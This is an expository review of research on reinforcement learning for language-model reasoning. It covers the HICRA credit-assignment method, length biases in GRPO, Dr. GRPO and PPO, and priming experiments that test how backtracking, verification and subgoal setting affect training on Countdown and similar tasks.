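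The evidence about subgoals is weaker still. Wang and colleagues sort their phrases into deduction, branching and backtracking, with no category for subgoals. In the table above, "first need to" is the only phrase that might introduce a subgoal, and its count falls by more than half while semantic entropy more than doubles. Separately plotting how often phrases such as "need to find" appear per trace would show whether such planning language had become more common, but not whether the model pursued the targets it stated.

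### Giving planning phrases more credit

The rise in accuracy alongside semantic entropy is a correlation. Longer traces have more room for checks and restarts, so greater length could produce the variety, and training could also be improving accuracy by some other route. Wang and colleagues therefore tried to intervene. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, A. Their algorithm, Hierarchy-Aware Credit Assignment or HICRA, changes it for planning tokens only:

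A_HICRA = A + α|A|

When α is 0.2, a planning token gets 1.2 times the usual advantage in a successful rollout and 0.8 times the usual penalty in a failed one. The table shows accuracy in percent under GRPO, then HICRA.

| Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.1 → 65.9 | 58.8 → 62.1 | 95.6 → 95.8 | 76.8 → 82.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.9 → 31.0 | 23.8 → 27.6 | 83.0 → 89.0 | 51.2 → 54.0 |
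| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 16.3 → 18.8 | 11.4 → 14.8 | 77.6 → 80.2 | 46.7 → 55.1 |

HICRA also gained 1.1 to 4.1 points on two other benchmarks, Minerva and OlympiadBench. The direction is consistent, but some of the tests are small. AMC 2023 has 40 problems, so the largest gain, 8.4 points, is between three and four problems. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, an earlier open training recipe called ORZ has exactly the same scores as HICRA on all six benchmarks. This may be a copying error, but if the scores are right, ORZ did as well as HICRA without giving planning phrases special credit.

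On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, HICRA gave no advantage over GRPO and training became unstable. Wang and colleagues think this model couldn't reliably carry out the plans that HICRA encouraged it to explore. That fits the two-phase account, though they proposed the explanation after seeing the results.

HICRA also changes which phrases spread. Under GRPO, a behaviour gets a positive direct push only if it appears in a larger share of correct rollouts than of wrong ones. HICRA multiplies the positive advantages of listed phrases by 1.2 and the negative ones by 0.8, so the direct push on a listed phrase is positive as long as its share among wrong rollouts is less than 1.5 times its share among correct ones. The advantages of the empty phrase that occurred in 2 of 3 correct rollouts and 4 of 5 wrong ones sum to about −0.5 under GRPO, but to about +0.6 under HICRA if the phrase is on the list. HICRA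 therefore favours listed phrases whether or not they help. The higher semantic entropy that Wang and colleagues observed under HICRA may be partly a direct effect of this bias, so it is weak evidence of better planning.

The gains in accuracy are harder to dismiss, but they could come from softer penalties in general rather than from planning. Wang and colleagues compared HICRA with a method that encourages uncertainty at every token, and HICRA did better. A closer control, which they do not report, would apply HICRA's formula to randomly chosen phrases of similar frequency. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) includes a roughly similar control for its own method, in which each token gets a random weight.

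Zhang (2026) warns in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment methods, against confusing how plausible a step looks with how much it causally contributes. Measuring a planning phrase's contribution would require returning the model to the point just before the phrase, substituting something else and comparing the success rates. Experiments that change individual tokens give some reason to think that planning words matter. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026), the few tokens whose correction restored a model's reasoning were disproportionately planning words. That study identified planning by keyword, which it acknowledges misses any planning without an explicit marker.

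### An inherited layer of planning

HICRA could work for the reason its designers give even if reinforcement learning didn't create the planning. Wang and colleagues describe the strategic layer as "inherited from the model's pre-training priors", and say that training rediscovers it and puts it to use. On this point, their account is closer to elicitation than "emergent" in their title might suggest.

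In Wang and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Base never reached the planning phase, while DeepSeek-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek-AI had already trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, entered it almost at once. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early focus on routine steps narrowed the base model's strategies too soon. A simpler explanation is that the distilled model had already seen thousands of examples of the listed planning phrases.

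In a more controlled comparison, *Select and Improve* (2026) first taught models to solve arithmetic problems by reasoning forwards, backwards or in a mixture of the two, and then applied reinforcement learning. Models taught only one strategy improved on the type of problem it suited and hardly at all on the other. The model taught both improved on both types, so what reinforcement learning could improve depended on the strategies the model had already learned.

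## Why responses get longer, and whether longer means more decomposition

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that part of such growth may come from the training algorithm, though people often take it as a sign of advanced reasoning.

Harder problems may need more steps, so a model that learns to solve them writes more. The model may also check and retry more often, which adds text without dividing the problem further. Or the formula that converts rewards into updates may favour long responses whether or not the extra text helps. In Countdown, a model can name two subgoals and reach the target of 32 in a few lines, or it can fill pages trying random expressions and checking each one without ever setting a subgoal.

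These explanations lead to different predictions. If the extra steps are necessary, length should grow mainly on problems the model is still learning to solve, and shortening responses should reduce accuracy. If the formula is responsible, length should keep growing after accuracy has stalled, and changing the formula should change the trend. The effect of retrying is harder to isolate, because retrying may be useful on hard problems but an unnecessary habit on easy ones.

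### How GRPO's formula depends on length

Besides giving every token in a response the same advantage, GRPO averages over the tokens of each response before averaging over the group. Leaving out the cap on the size of each update, it maximises

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ Aᵢ ρᵢₜ

where G is the number of rollouts, Lᵢ is the length of rollout i in tokens, Aᵢ is its advantage, and ρᵢₜ is the new probability of its t-th token divided by the old one. Each token therefore has a weight of A/L, apart from the factor 1/G that all of them share.

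In GRPO, each token in a wrong response with an advantage of −1 gets a weight of −0.01 if the response is 100 tokens long, but only −0.001 if it is 1,000 tokens long. For a correct response with an advantage of +1, the weights are +0.01 and +0.001. GRPO therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and reinforces short correct answers more than long ones.

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, object that a longer response also has more tokens, so the weights add up to −1 at either length. That is true, but the bias remains. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and the standard policy gradient multiplies this sum by the advantage without dividing by length. GRPO does divide by length, so it penalizes the 1,000-token response as a whole a tenth as strongly as the 100-token one.

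Liu and colleagues propose a corrected version called Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"). It divides by a constant, such as the maximum response length, instead of by each response's length. It also stops dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation, so the advantage is the reward minus the group mean.

Suppose a model can give only four responses to a problem, each with a probability of 25%. Two are correct and 400 tokens long. The other two are wrong, one 100 tokens long and the other 1,000. The table shows the effect of one small update under each method, scaled so that each correct response gains two percentage points (the constant for Dr. GRPO is 1,000).

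| Response | Weight per token, GRPO | Probability after GRPO | Weight per token, Dr. GRPO | Probability after Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 400 tokens | +0.0025 | 27% | +0.0005 | 27% |
| Correct, 400 tokens | +0.0025 | 27% | +0.0005 | 27% |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.01 | 20.75% | −0.0005 | 23% |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.001 | 25.25% | −0.0005 | 23% |
| **Average length (475 before)** | | **489** | | **469** |

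Under GRPO, the long wrong response becomes slightly more likely, because the short wrong one loses so much probability that every other response gains. The average length rises under GRPO and falls under Dr. GRPO, even though the rewards are identical. The direction of each change depends on whether the correct or the wrong responses vary more in length. If the two 400-token responses were the wrong ones, the average would fall under GRPO and rise under Dr. GRPO. In a real model, all responses depend on the same weights, so training can't adjust each one separately.

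Dividing by the standard deviation causes a different distortion. The standard deviation is largest when half the group is correct, so problems that the model nearly always or almost never solves get extra weight. With eight rollouts, a problem with one correct answer counts about 1.5 times as much, relative to a problem with four, as it would if GRPO divided both by the same number.

The length bias can also spread particular phrases. Abdulsalam and colleagues' rule compares a behaviour's share among correct and wrong rollouts, treating all rollouts as equally long. Suppose two of four rollouts are correct, and "let's try again" appears once in a correct response of 500 tokens and once in each of two wrong responses of 2,000 tokens. Without the division by length, the phrase's advantages sum to 1 − 2 = −1, so the update makes it less likely. With the division, its weights sum to 1/500 −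 2/2,000 = +0.001, so the update makes it more likely. A stated subgoal that appeared in the same responses would spread in the same way, even if it had not helped to solve anything.

### What happens when the formula changes

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems with GRPO and with their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Responses got longer as reward rose under both methods. When the reward began to level off, responses kept getting longer under GRPO, while Dr. GRPO limited their growth. On five benchmarks, wrong answers were much shorter under Dr. GRPO, with no loss of accuracy. Dr. GRPO also raised the score of a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on AIME 2024 from 16.7% to 43.3% (from 5 of the 30 problems to 13).

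The division by length therefore seems to cause much of the late growth, but probably not all of the early growth. Even so, the early growth may not have been necessary for solving the problems. The model may have been learning to write out solutions at all, as with the small Qwen models in SimpleRL-Zoo.

The bias also occurs in implementations of PPO, an older algorithm. PPO's formula doesn't divide by response length, but Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations, including one from an earlier project by Zeng and colleagues, and found that all of them did. They suspect that developers carried the division over from pretraining code, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length. Several replications of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's length growth used such code, so they were subject to the bias even though they used PPO.

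Removing a length bias doesn't always shorten responses. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied GSPO, a variant of GRPO that computes the probability ratio for whole responses instead of single tokens. When they removed GSPO's division by length, responses to validation problems averaged 3,940 tokens for Qwen2.5-7B-Base, compared with 2,611 under ordinary GSPO, and 11,014 tokens for a 30-billion-parameter model, compared with 6,757. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was also higher, at 14.7% compared with 11.8% for the smaller model and 83.6% compared with 76.7% for the larger.

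The same formula can explain both this result and the results for Dr. GRPO, which seem to contradict each other. In GSPO, a cap on large updates discards more wrong responses than correct ones, so correct responses dominate the update, and dividing by length favours the shorter correct ones. The researchers also think the bias matters less in GRPO because the contributions of correct and wrong responses roughly balance. However, these contributions also balance in the four-response example, where the average length still rises.

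In one comparison, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct was trained twice with the same data and settings, changing only the loss function. Its responses got longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO, so a report that responses got longer means little unless it names the loss function.

### Negative rewards and reluctance to stop

Fatemi and colleagues explain length growth under PPO in another way. PPO trains a second network to predict the final reward from an unfinished response, and uses the prediction errors to give each token its own advantage. If the reward comes only at the end and the predictions barely change along the way, the only large error is at the last token. Call it R, the reward minus the last prediction. PPO passes a share λ of this error to the token before, λ² to the one before that, and so on. Over T tokens the shares add up to about R/(1 − λ), so their average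 is

R / (T(1 − λ))

The loss is proportional to minus this average. For a wrong response (R = −1), with the common setting λ = 0.95, the loss is about 0.2 at 100 tokens and 0.02 at 1,000, so a longer wrong response has a lower loss. For a correct response (R = +1), the losses are about −0.2 and −0.02, so a shorter one has a lower loss.

The argument holds only if future rewards are not discounted, λ is below 1, and the code averages the loss over the response. If λ equals 1, every token gets the full error and the main term no longer depends on length. R must also have the same sign as the reward. When the prediction network fully predicts a failure, R is zero and the push on length disappears.

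A lower loss is also not enough to make a model write more, because the update changes token probabilities and treats the length of each sampled response as fixed. The argument is more convincing about the token that ends the response. With λ = 0.95, that token receives the full penalty for a wrong answer, while a token 100 places earlier receives only 0.6% of it. Training therefore makes the model less likely to stop where it stopped before. Fatemi and colleagues show that a negative advantage also lowers the probability of the final token under GRPO. Dr. GRPO does not remove this effect, which may be another reason responses still grew under it.

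To test the idea, they used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, even with extensive sampling, so the reward was always −0.5. Responses grew longer as the loss fell. Since the model never produced a correct answer, the growth cannot have come from reinforcing successful reasoning. When they trained the same model with GRPO on four olympiad problems it couldn't solve, responses shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. Because every reward was equal, only the penalty for drifting from the reference model still influenced training, and the researchers think this penalty is smaller for short responses.

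Fatemi and colleagues also found that correct responses tend to be shorter than wrong ones. On a 500-problem sample from MATH, the same 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 3,518 tokens when right and 11,519 when wrong. For Phi-4, which is not a reasoning model, the averages were 529 and 1,107. Hard problems tend to produce both longer responses and more mistakes, so these averages don't show that brevity improves accuracy. Comparing correct and wrong attempts at the same problem would control for difficulty.

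### Longer answers to problems already solved

If responses grow longer because problems need more steps, they should not grow longer on problems the model already solves every time. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Anti-Length Shift* by tracking problems for which every rollout was correct at the start of training. A problem contributes nothing to a GRPO update while all its rollouts are correct. Responses to these problems still became longer, on both training and unseen problems. Fine-tuning the base model on examples also lengthened responses to these problems.

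Words such as "however" and "wait" also became more common on both easy and hard problems, especially the hard ones. Wu and colleagues think the model learned to hesitate and check on hard problems and then did the same on easy ones. This is plausible, but their version of GRPO still divided by response length, so the loss function may have encouraged the habit on hard problems before it spread to easy ones. Repeating the experiment with Dr. GRPO would help show whether the length division contributed.

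They then tried to reverse the growth. Their method applies only to groups in which all 32 rollouts are correct, and cuts off any response more than three standard deviations longer than the group's average. A response that loses its final answer this way counts as wrong. Under GRPO's formula, one wrong rollout among 32 has an advantage of −√31, or about −5.6, while each of the others has only +0.18. This helps explain how cutting only about 0.5% of responses could have such a large effect.

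For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, average length on AIME 2024 fell from 15,498 tokens to 3,342, while accuracy rose from 30.0% to 43.1%. The cuts may not have caused the rise in accuracy, because the model was also trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and a 4,000-token limit. An earlier model trained on the same problems without this method reached 40.3% with 9,430 tokens. With the same 4,000-token limit, a 32-billion-parameter model fell from 72.4% to 65.3%. With an 8,000-token limit, it scored 73.2% using about 4,150 tokens instead of the original 10,300. More than half of the original text was evidently unnecessary, but some of the rest was needed.

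*ExpThink* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a different sign of wasted length. Over about 55 training steps, the average response shortened only from around 8,000 tokens to 6,300, while the shortest correct response found so far for each problem fell from an average of 5,500 tokens to 1,000. The gap is less striking than it looks, because the record for the shortest response can only fall as the model makes more attempts, even if the model doesn't change, and an unusually short correct response may be a lucky guess.

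Bian and colleagues got better evidence by rewarding short answers. A correct response got the full reward if it was at most 10% longer than the shortest one found so far, and half the reward otherwise. Qwen3-8B's average length on the 500 MATH problems fell from 5,315 tokens to 756, while its accuracy rose from 93.0% to 94.2%. A harsher version gave no reward to correct but long responses. Under that rule, a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote 314 tokens on average, and its accuracy on the same problems fell from 81.0% before training to 43.6%. They did not examine what disappeared from the traces, so the shorter responses may have lost checks, repetition, subgoals, or some of each.

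### Different tasks, different trends

Task difficulty also affects response length. Liu, Yin and colleagues trained their vision-language model with GSPO on questions about charts, diagrams and science, and its responses got shorter. After they added a set of mathematics problems, the responses got longer. They attribute the reversal to the more complex reasoning that mathematics requires. That may be right, but harder problems also produce more wrong answers, which would lengthen responses through the loss function, so response length alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

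In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning shortened a model's reasoning on a task that most people would call hard. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-30B-A3B to propose ways of improving the training of small language models. Another model turned each proposal into code, and the reward was how well the result performed, or zero if the code failed. The reasoning traces quickly became shorter, while the proposals stayed about the same length.

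To find out why reasoning got shorter during training, Si and colleagues compared the 30% of proposals with the longest reasoning and the 30% with the shortest. Proposals with longer reasoning more often failed to run. The researchers suggest that longer reasoning led to more complicated ideas, which were harder to implement, so training favoured brief reasoning and simple ideas. In one of the two tasks, two common ideas made up 51 of 128 proposals at the start and 119 of 128 near the end. The average reward rose, but the best reward showed no clear improvement. Outcome-based training can therefore shorten reasoning when shorter reasoning leads to higher rewards, and a rising average reward doesn't guarantee that shorter reasoning finds better ideas.

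### What a larger budget can buy

Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that the response length limit during training matters, in *Beyond What Seems Necessary*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO to solve polynomial equations, with limits from 128 to 4,096 tokens. They then measured pass@10 on new equations and on a different task in which the model had to evaluate expressions with mixed arithmetic operations.

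Performance on equations peaked with a training limit of 256 tokens and dropped slightly at higher limits, while performance on the arithmetic task kept improving up to 4,096. The pattern remained when every trained model could use up to 4,096 tokens in the test, so the models with small training limits weren't simply running out of tokens.

In the training curves for limits of 128 or 256 tokens, the reward stayed near zero for a long time, then rose just as responses suddenly became shorter. The model had learned to answer with little intermediate reasoning. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, responses grew throughout training. Xue and colleagues conclude that the small limits led to a method that worked on equations but transferred poorly, while the large limit left room for a step-by-step method that transferred better.

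In this experiment, length does seem related to decomposition. Unfinished responses earn no reward, so a tight length limit can eliminate step-by-step solutions even when they would have been correct. But the experiment covers one small model and one pair of tasks, and the researchers did not count subgoals. It shows that a higher limit allowed a more transferable method to develop, not that longer responses are better in general.

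Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, encouraged length directly. They penalised wrong responses that fell short of a target length, by 0.1 for every 3,000 missing tokens, and also penalised repeated sequences of tokens. Correct responses had no length target. Qwen3-4B-Base trained with GSPO and these penalties averaged 53.8% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.4% with GSPO alone. On three benchmarks from other fields, it averaged 67.6%, compared with 66.1%.

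With the length incentive, training no longer rewarded outcomes alone, but this is one of the few length experiments that also counted subgoals. A language-model judge found more subgoal setting, verification, backtracking and enumeration with the incentive, and the backtracking count rose from 103 to 121. These are total counts, so if responses grew by more than about 17%, backtracking became less frequent per token. The subgoal count also needs adjusting for response length.

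The researchers also measured exploration by counting the distinct ten-token sequences in a response. This count had a correlation above 0.96 with length, which is expected because almost every additional token creates a new sequence unless the model repeats itself. A response could score high by trying many approaches or by stating one approach in many words. When the researchers rewarded length without penalising repetition, accuracy still improved, but part of the added length was repeated text.

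### An optimal number of steps

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, argue mathematically that splitting a problem should help but should eventually stop helping. They treat answering a question as choosing one of N possible answers. Their analysis suggests that the error grows in proportion to N^(2/d), where d is the number of dimensions the model effectively uses to represent its input. The error grows because the model has to draw finer distinctions between inputs when there are more possible answers.

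Now suppose the model makes n smaller choices in a row, each among m options, with mⁿ = N. The chance of a mistake somewhere is at most the sum of the chances at each step, so the total error is roughly proportional to

n × N^(2/(nd))

Adding steps makes each choice easier but creates more opportunities for a mistake. Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives the best number of steps, n* = (2/d) ln N. The best number of options per step is then e^(d/2), which does not depend on the size of the task.

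Take 64 possible answers and d = 2, so that the expression becomes n × 64^(1/n).

| Number of steps | Options at each step | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 2.30 | 11.5 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 12 | 1.41 | 17 |

The error is lowest at ln 64, or about 4.2 steps. Going from one step to two removes three quarters of the error, while going from three to four removes little more. Twelve steps are slightly worse than two. With twelve steps, the figure of 1.41 options per step represents redundancy, because twelve choices between two options create 4,096 paths to only 64 answers.

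The optimal number of steps depends heavily on d. For the 7,680 combinations in the Countdown puzzle, the formula gives about nine steps if d is 2 but only two if d is 10. Nadgir and colleagues expect more capable models to capture more of the relevant dimensions and so need fewer steps. If so, the best response length could fall as a model improves, even if it still breaks problems into parts.

The researchers trained small transformers (the type of network used in language models) on artificial tasks with a known tree of choices, and errors were lowest at intermediate depths. They also used prompts to vary how much Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3 wrote when solving math problems, and again often found the lowest error at an intermediate length. They don't consider this definitive. The hardest group of AIME problems had no clear optimum, and a prompt that asks for a shorter answer may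 change the method as well as the length.

The theory also assumes that the model can already recognise the plausible next steps. It explains why a procedure that splits problems well could earn more reward, but not how reinforcement learning finds one. Formally, each step is the choice of one token, but many of these choices are almost forced. In the Countdown trace, the model had real alternatives to making 8, but few for most of the words it used to state that goal. Checking the same sum five times adds dozens of tokens without splitting the problem any further.

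### What a length curve can show

The length of a response is the number of steps multiplied by their average length, and steps include checks, false starts and repetition as well as progress towards a subgoal. A length curve can't show whether the number of steps has changed, or how many steps are of each kind.

Some reasoning models trained in 2026 came to write longer responses and others shorter ones, often because the developers intended it. Wu and colleagues trained theirs to be brief, and Wang, Yan and colleagues trained theirs to write more. Apriel-Reasoner wrote about a third less after reinforcement learning but stated nearly three times as many subgoals. In SimpleRL-Zoo, by contrast, many models wrote longer responses without reflecting more often.

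A rise or fall in response length is, by itself, only weak evidence for or against decomposition. Length is more informative if researchers plot it separately for correct and wrong answers, track it on problems the model could already solve, and repeat the training run with a loss that doesn't divide by response length. If responses still grow under that loss, and the growth is mainly in correct answers to newly solved problems, that would suggest the additional text is useful. Researchers would still have to read the traces to find out whether it contains more subgoals.

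## Experiments that change a model before reinforcement learning

Researchers can test whether the behaviours a model starts with affect how much it improves by adding or removing a behaviour before reinforcement learning and keeping the rest of the training the same. This is a more direct test than counts, phrase statistics and length curves, which only describe what happens while a model trains. Comparing those measurements across models can't isolate the effect of a behaviour, because models that behave differently usually differ in many other ways. Gandhi and colleagues ran the best-known experiments of this kind, using Countdown.

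### Two models, one puzzle

The experiments first compared two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Both were trained with PPO for 250 steps, with four attempts at each puzzle and at most 1,024 tokens per response. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and the right format earned another 0.1. The two models started with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate, and by the end it solved about 60% of the puzzles, while Llama solved about 30%.

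Gandhi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini count the four behaviours in the models' traces. Before training, Qwen produced all four substantially more often than Llama. Qwen's improvement coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking in particular, while Llama showed little of any behaviour throughout. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, generally showed the behaviours more often than the small Llama but less often than Qwen, and it rarely backtracked.

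This comparison can't establish a cause, because Qwen may also have been better at arithmetic, for example, or have seen more puzzles of this type in pretraining. The researchers therefore tried to give Llama the behaviours it lacked.

### Adding behaviours with a thousand examples

They did this by priming, a short fine-tuning on example traces before reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote solutions to 1,200 Countdown puzzles under instructions to use certain behaviours and no others, and 1,000 of these solutions served as training examples. There were five sets of traces:

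- backtracking only
- backtracking and verification
- backtracking and subgoal setting
- backtracking and backward chaining
- all four behaviours

After priming with sets that contained backtracking, both models improved substantially during reinforcement learning, and Llama caught up with Qwen. Since every set contained backtracking, the experiment can't show what subgoal setting does by itself. But it suggests that a model can improve at Countdown without examples of stated subgoals, because Claude was not allowed to state any in the first two sets.

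Gandhi and colleagues tested whether priming helped only by making responses longer, which gives a model more computation before it answers. They primed Llama with empty traces, and separately with placeholder tokens matching the length of the all-four traces. In both cases, Llama reached only about 30–35%, much as it had without priming. Empty traces also harmed Qwen, which stopped using the behaviours it had started with. However, a model that learns to leave its trace empty loses all of its written reasoning, so the Qwen result doesn't isolate the effect of removing the four behaviours.

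The placeholder control also has a gap, because Claude's traces contained a lot of relevant arithmetic as well as the target behaviours, and the placeholders contained neither. A closer control would contain ordinary calculation without search. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, ran a similar test with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They used a search program to write Countdown traces that either went straight to the solution or first took one wrong turn and backtracked. After reinforcement learning, the model primed with direct solutions scored 38.9%, and the one primed with a single backtrack scored 69.7%. Both sets contained correct intermediate steps, so priming with a worked decomposition alone was much less useful than priming with one that included a failed attempt.

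### Examples with wrong answers

Gandhi and colleagues also primed Llama only with traces that used all four behaviours but reached wrong answers. After reinforcement learning, it did as well as a Llama model primed with correct solutions. Priming therefore can't have worked mainly by teaching the model correct answers.

Jin, Paladugu and Xiong (2025), in *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them*, found the same in a different setting, where a model answers questions through repeated web searches. They studied four behaviours: checking information against several sources, judging which sources are reliable, changing the search strategy, and recovering from mistakes. Subgoal setting was not among them. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 23.6% on three benchmarks after priming on examples that showed all four behaviours and reached correct answers, and 23.5%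 when the examples' answers were wrong. Without priming, it averaged 13.9%.

Priming with examples chosen only for their correct answers gave 20.0%, so most of the improvement over no priming didn't require selecting for behaviour. The examples that Jin and colleagues chose for behaviour were also longer, averaging 6.8 steps compared with 3.9 for those chosen for correctness. Some of the remaining advantage of selecting for behaviour may come from showing the model longer searches.

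The reasoning does have to be about the given problem. When Cai and colleagues paired each problem with a trace written for a different one, accuracy after reinforcement learning was 0% on all three tasks. The shuffled traces still contained backtracking in the usual form, but the model had learned to respond to problems with irrelevant reasoning, and reinforcement learning could not correct this. An incorrect solution to the given problem at least contains relevant attempts, and reinforcement learning can favor the better ones.

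### Why training reduced subgoal setting

When Gandhi and colleagues primed Llama with all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification but reduced subgoal setting and backward chaining. When they instead primed it with backtracking and either subgoal setting or backward chaining, the behaviour paired with backtracking persisted. The effect of the same reward on subgoal setting therefore depended on what else the model had learned to do.

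Countdown itself is probably part of the explanation. A solution that uses four numbers takes three operations, so it has only two intermediate results, and there is little to break into parts. Attempts are also short. If each takes about 20 tokens, around 50 fit within the 1,024-token limit. That many random attempts would still solve the puzzle with 25, 30, 3 and 4 only about 10% of the time, so it helps to choose promising ones. But a model can choose a promising expression without first stating a subgoal, and the tokens it saves leave room for another attempt.

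Gandhi and colleagues expect the useful behaviours to depend on the task, and consider backtracking and verification the most critical ones for Countdown. This explains why subgoal setting might decline, but not why it persisted alongside backtracking alone. Verification may have taken over the function of subgoals. If a model aims for 8 and gets 2, the mismatch shows that it should change course, even if it never learned to check its final result. Once it also checks every total against the target, the stated subgoal adds less.

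Subgoal setting may instead have persisted without being useful. If nearly every primed trace stated a subgoal, correct and wrong attempts hardly differed in this respect, so by Abdulsalam and colleagues' rule, training would have changed it little. The rule is for GRPO, but PPO probably works similarly here, since it also learns from differences in reward. Comparing how often correct and wrong attempts stated subgoals in each condition would help distinguish these explanations.

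The decline may also partly reflect a change in what the model wrote down. Late in its training, the unprimed Qwen stopped writing comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one expression after another until it found the answer. Llama may likewise have stopped writing "I need to make 8" while still making 8 and multiplying it by 4, which would lower its subgoal count. But a general tendency to leave reasoning unwritten can't fully explain the decline, because the primed Llama's stated checks became more frequent over the same training.

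### A task with more steps

If Countdown is too short for subgoals to matter much, they should help more on problems with long chains of dependent steps. *Behavior Injection* (Cen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest test. It trained models on iGSM, a set of artificial school-style word problems in which each quantity depends on others. The training problems take 15 to 20 operations to solve, which is too many for guessing whole solutions to work.

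Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned small models on 2,000 worked solutions. In one version, they added three behaviours to the solutions. "Subgoal computation" means splitting a complicated equation into intermediate results. "Information analysis" means gathering the known quantities before a calculation. "Reflection" means starting on a quantity that can't be calculated yet, recognising this and going back. Subgoal computation appeared in every step, and the other two each appeared with a probability of 10%. The table shows accuracy on 20-operation problems before and after reinforcement learning with GRPO.

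| Model | Ordinary solutions | Solutions with added behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 40.2% → 46.2% | 44.8% → 91.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 38.0% → 57.2% | 59.2% → 89.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.6% → 31.0% | 40.4% → 64.6% |

Unlike Gandhi and colleagues, Cen and colleagues also added each behaviour separately. Subgoal computation alone made the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen more accurate before reinforcement learning and increased its gain from that training. For Llama, any single behaviour raised accuracy above the baseline but added little to the gain from reinforcement learning. Combining the behaviours worked far better than adding any one alone.

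So a form of decomposition can help by itself, at least in one small model. But subgoal computation isn't quite the same as subgoal setting, because the model can calculate a result without naming it first. Some of the benefit may also come from easier arithmetic.

Cen and colleagues also suggest why priming helps. They show that the effect of one GRPO update on a problem is proportional to √(α(1 − α)), where α is the share of correct rollouts, and to a second term that measures how far learning from one response carries over to others. The first factor is largest when half the rollouts are correct and zero when all or none are. On iGSM, the primed models had the most problems with mixed results and the largest estimated effect per update. Priming may therefore help partly by giving the model more problems it can learn from, regardless of how much the behaviours contribute to each solution.

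However, a model doesn't need a high score before reinforcement learning to do well after it. On PromptBench, a second set of artificial reasoning problems, the small Qwen scored 2.2% after fine-tuning on solutions with the added behaviours and 13.6% after fine-tuning on ordinary solutions. Reinforcement learning then raised these scores to 55.2% and 37.8% respectively. Choosing the fine-tuned model with the higher accuracy would have meant discarding the better starting point.

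### How much backtracking to teach

Cai and colleagues varied the number of backtracks in their example traces on three tasks. In Arc 1D, the model infers a rule that changes one row of cells into another. The Countdown puzzles had four to six numbers, and the Sudoku grids had 30 to 60 empty cells. The table gives accuracy before any training, then after priming and reinforcement learning.

| Task | Before training | Primed with no backtracks | Best number of backtracks | Accuracy with that number |
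|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc 1D | 1.8% | 90.8% | 0 | 90.8% |
| Countdown | 0.4% | 38.9% | 1 | 69.7% |
| Sudoku | 0% | 14.4% | 5 | 28.9% |

The researchers conclude that harder problems need more backtracking in the examples. This is plausible, since a larger search offers more wrong turns, but three tasks are weak evidence for a trend. The tasks also differ in more than difficulty. The Arc 1D example traces used a small set of hand-written transformations, so a model could learn the likely rules directly and have little need to search. Even on Sudoku, the hardest task, more backtracking was not always better, since training broke down with ten backtracks as well as with one.

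Priming can also help without adding search. Cai and colleagues took short traces from models already trained with reinforcement learning and used them to prime fresh copies of the original model. These traces rarely contained words such as "wait", yet the correct ones improved the final results on six of eight tasks. The two exceptions were Countdown and Sudoku, where systematic search is most obviously useful. Gandhi and colleagues' choice of Countdown probably makes backtracking look more important than it is for reasoning in general.

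### Changing the text a model learns from

Priming a model on Countdown traces teaches it how to approach the puzzle researchers then test it on. Gandhi and colleagues therefore tried to produce the same improvement with general mathematical text. Even mathematical writing seldom shows backtracking or verification, so they selected one set of OpenWebMath documents that showed the four behaviours and another that showed almost none.

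Qwen-2.5-32B rewrote both sets as questions, thoughts and answers, with 8.3 million tokens in each. Llama then continued pretraining on one of the sets before reinforcement learning on Countdown. The version trained on text rich in the behaviours matched Qwen's performance and kept using those behaviours throughout. The version trained on the other set improved only a little and behaved much like the original Llama. This is stronger evidence than the results from Countdown priming, because the examples were not about the puzzle and both versions saw the same amount of mathematics in the same format.

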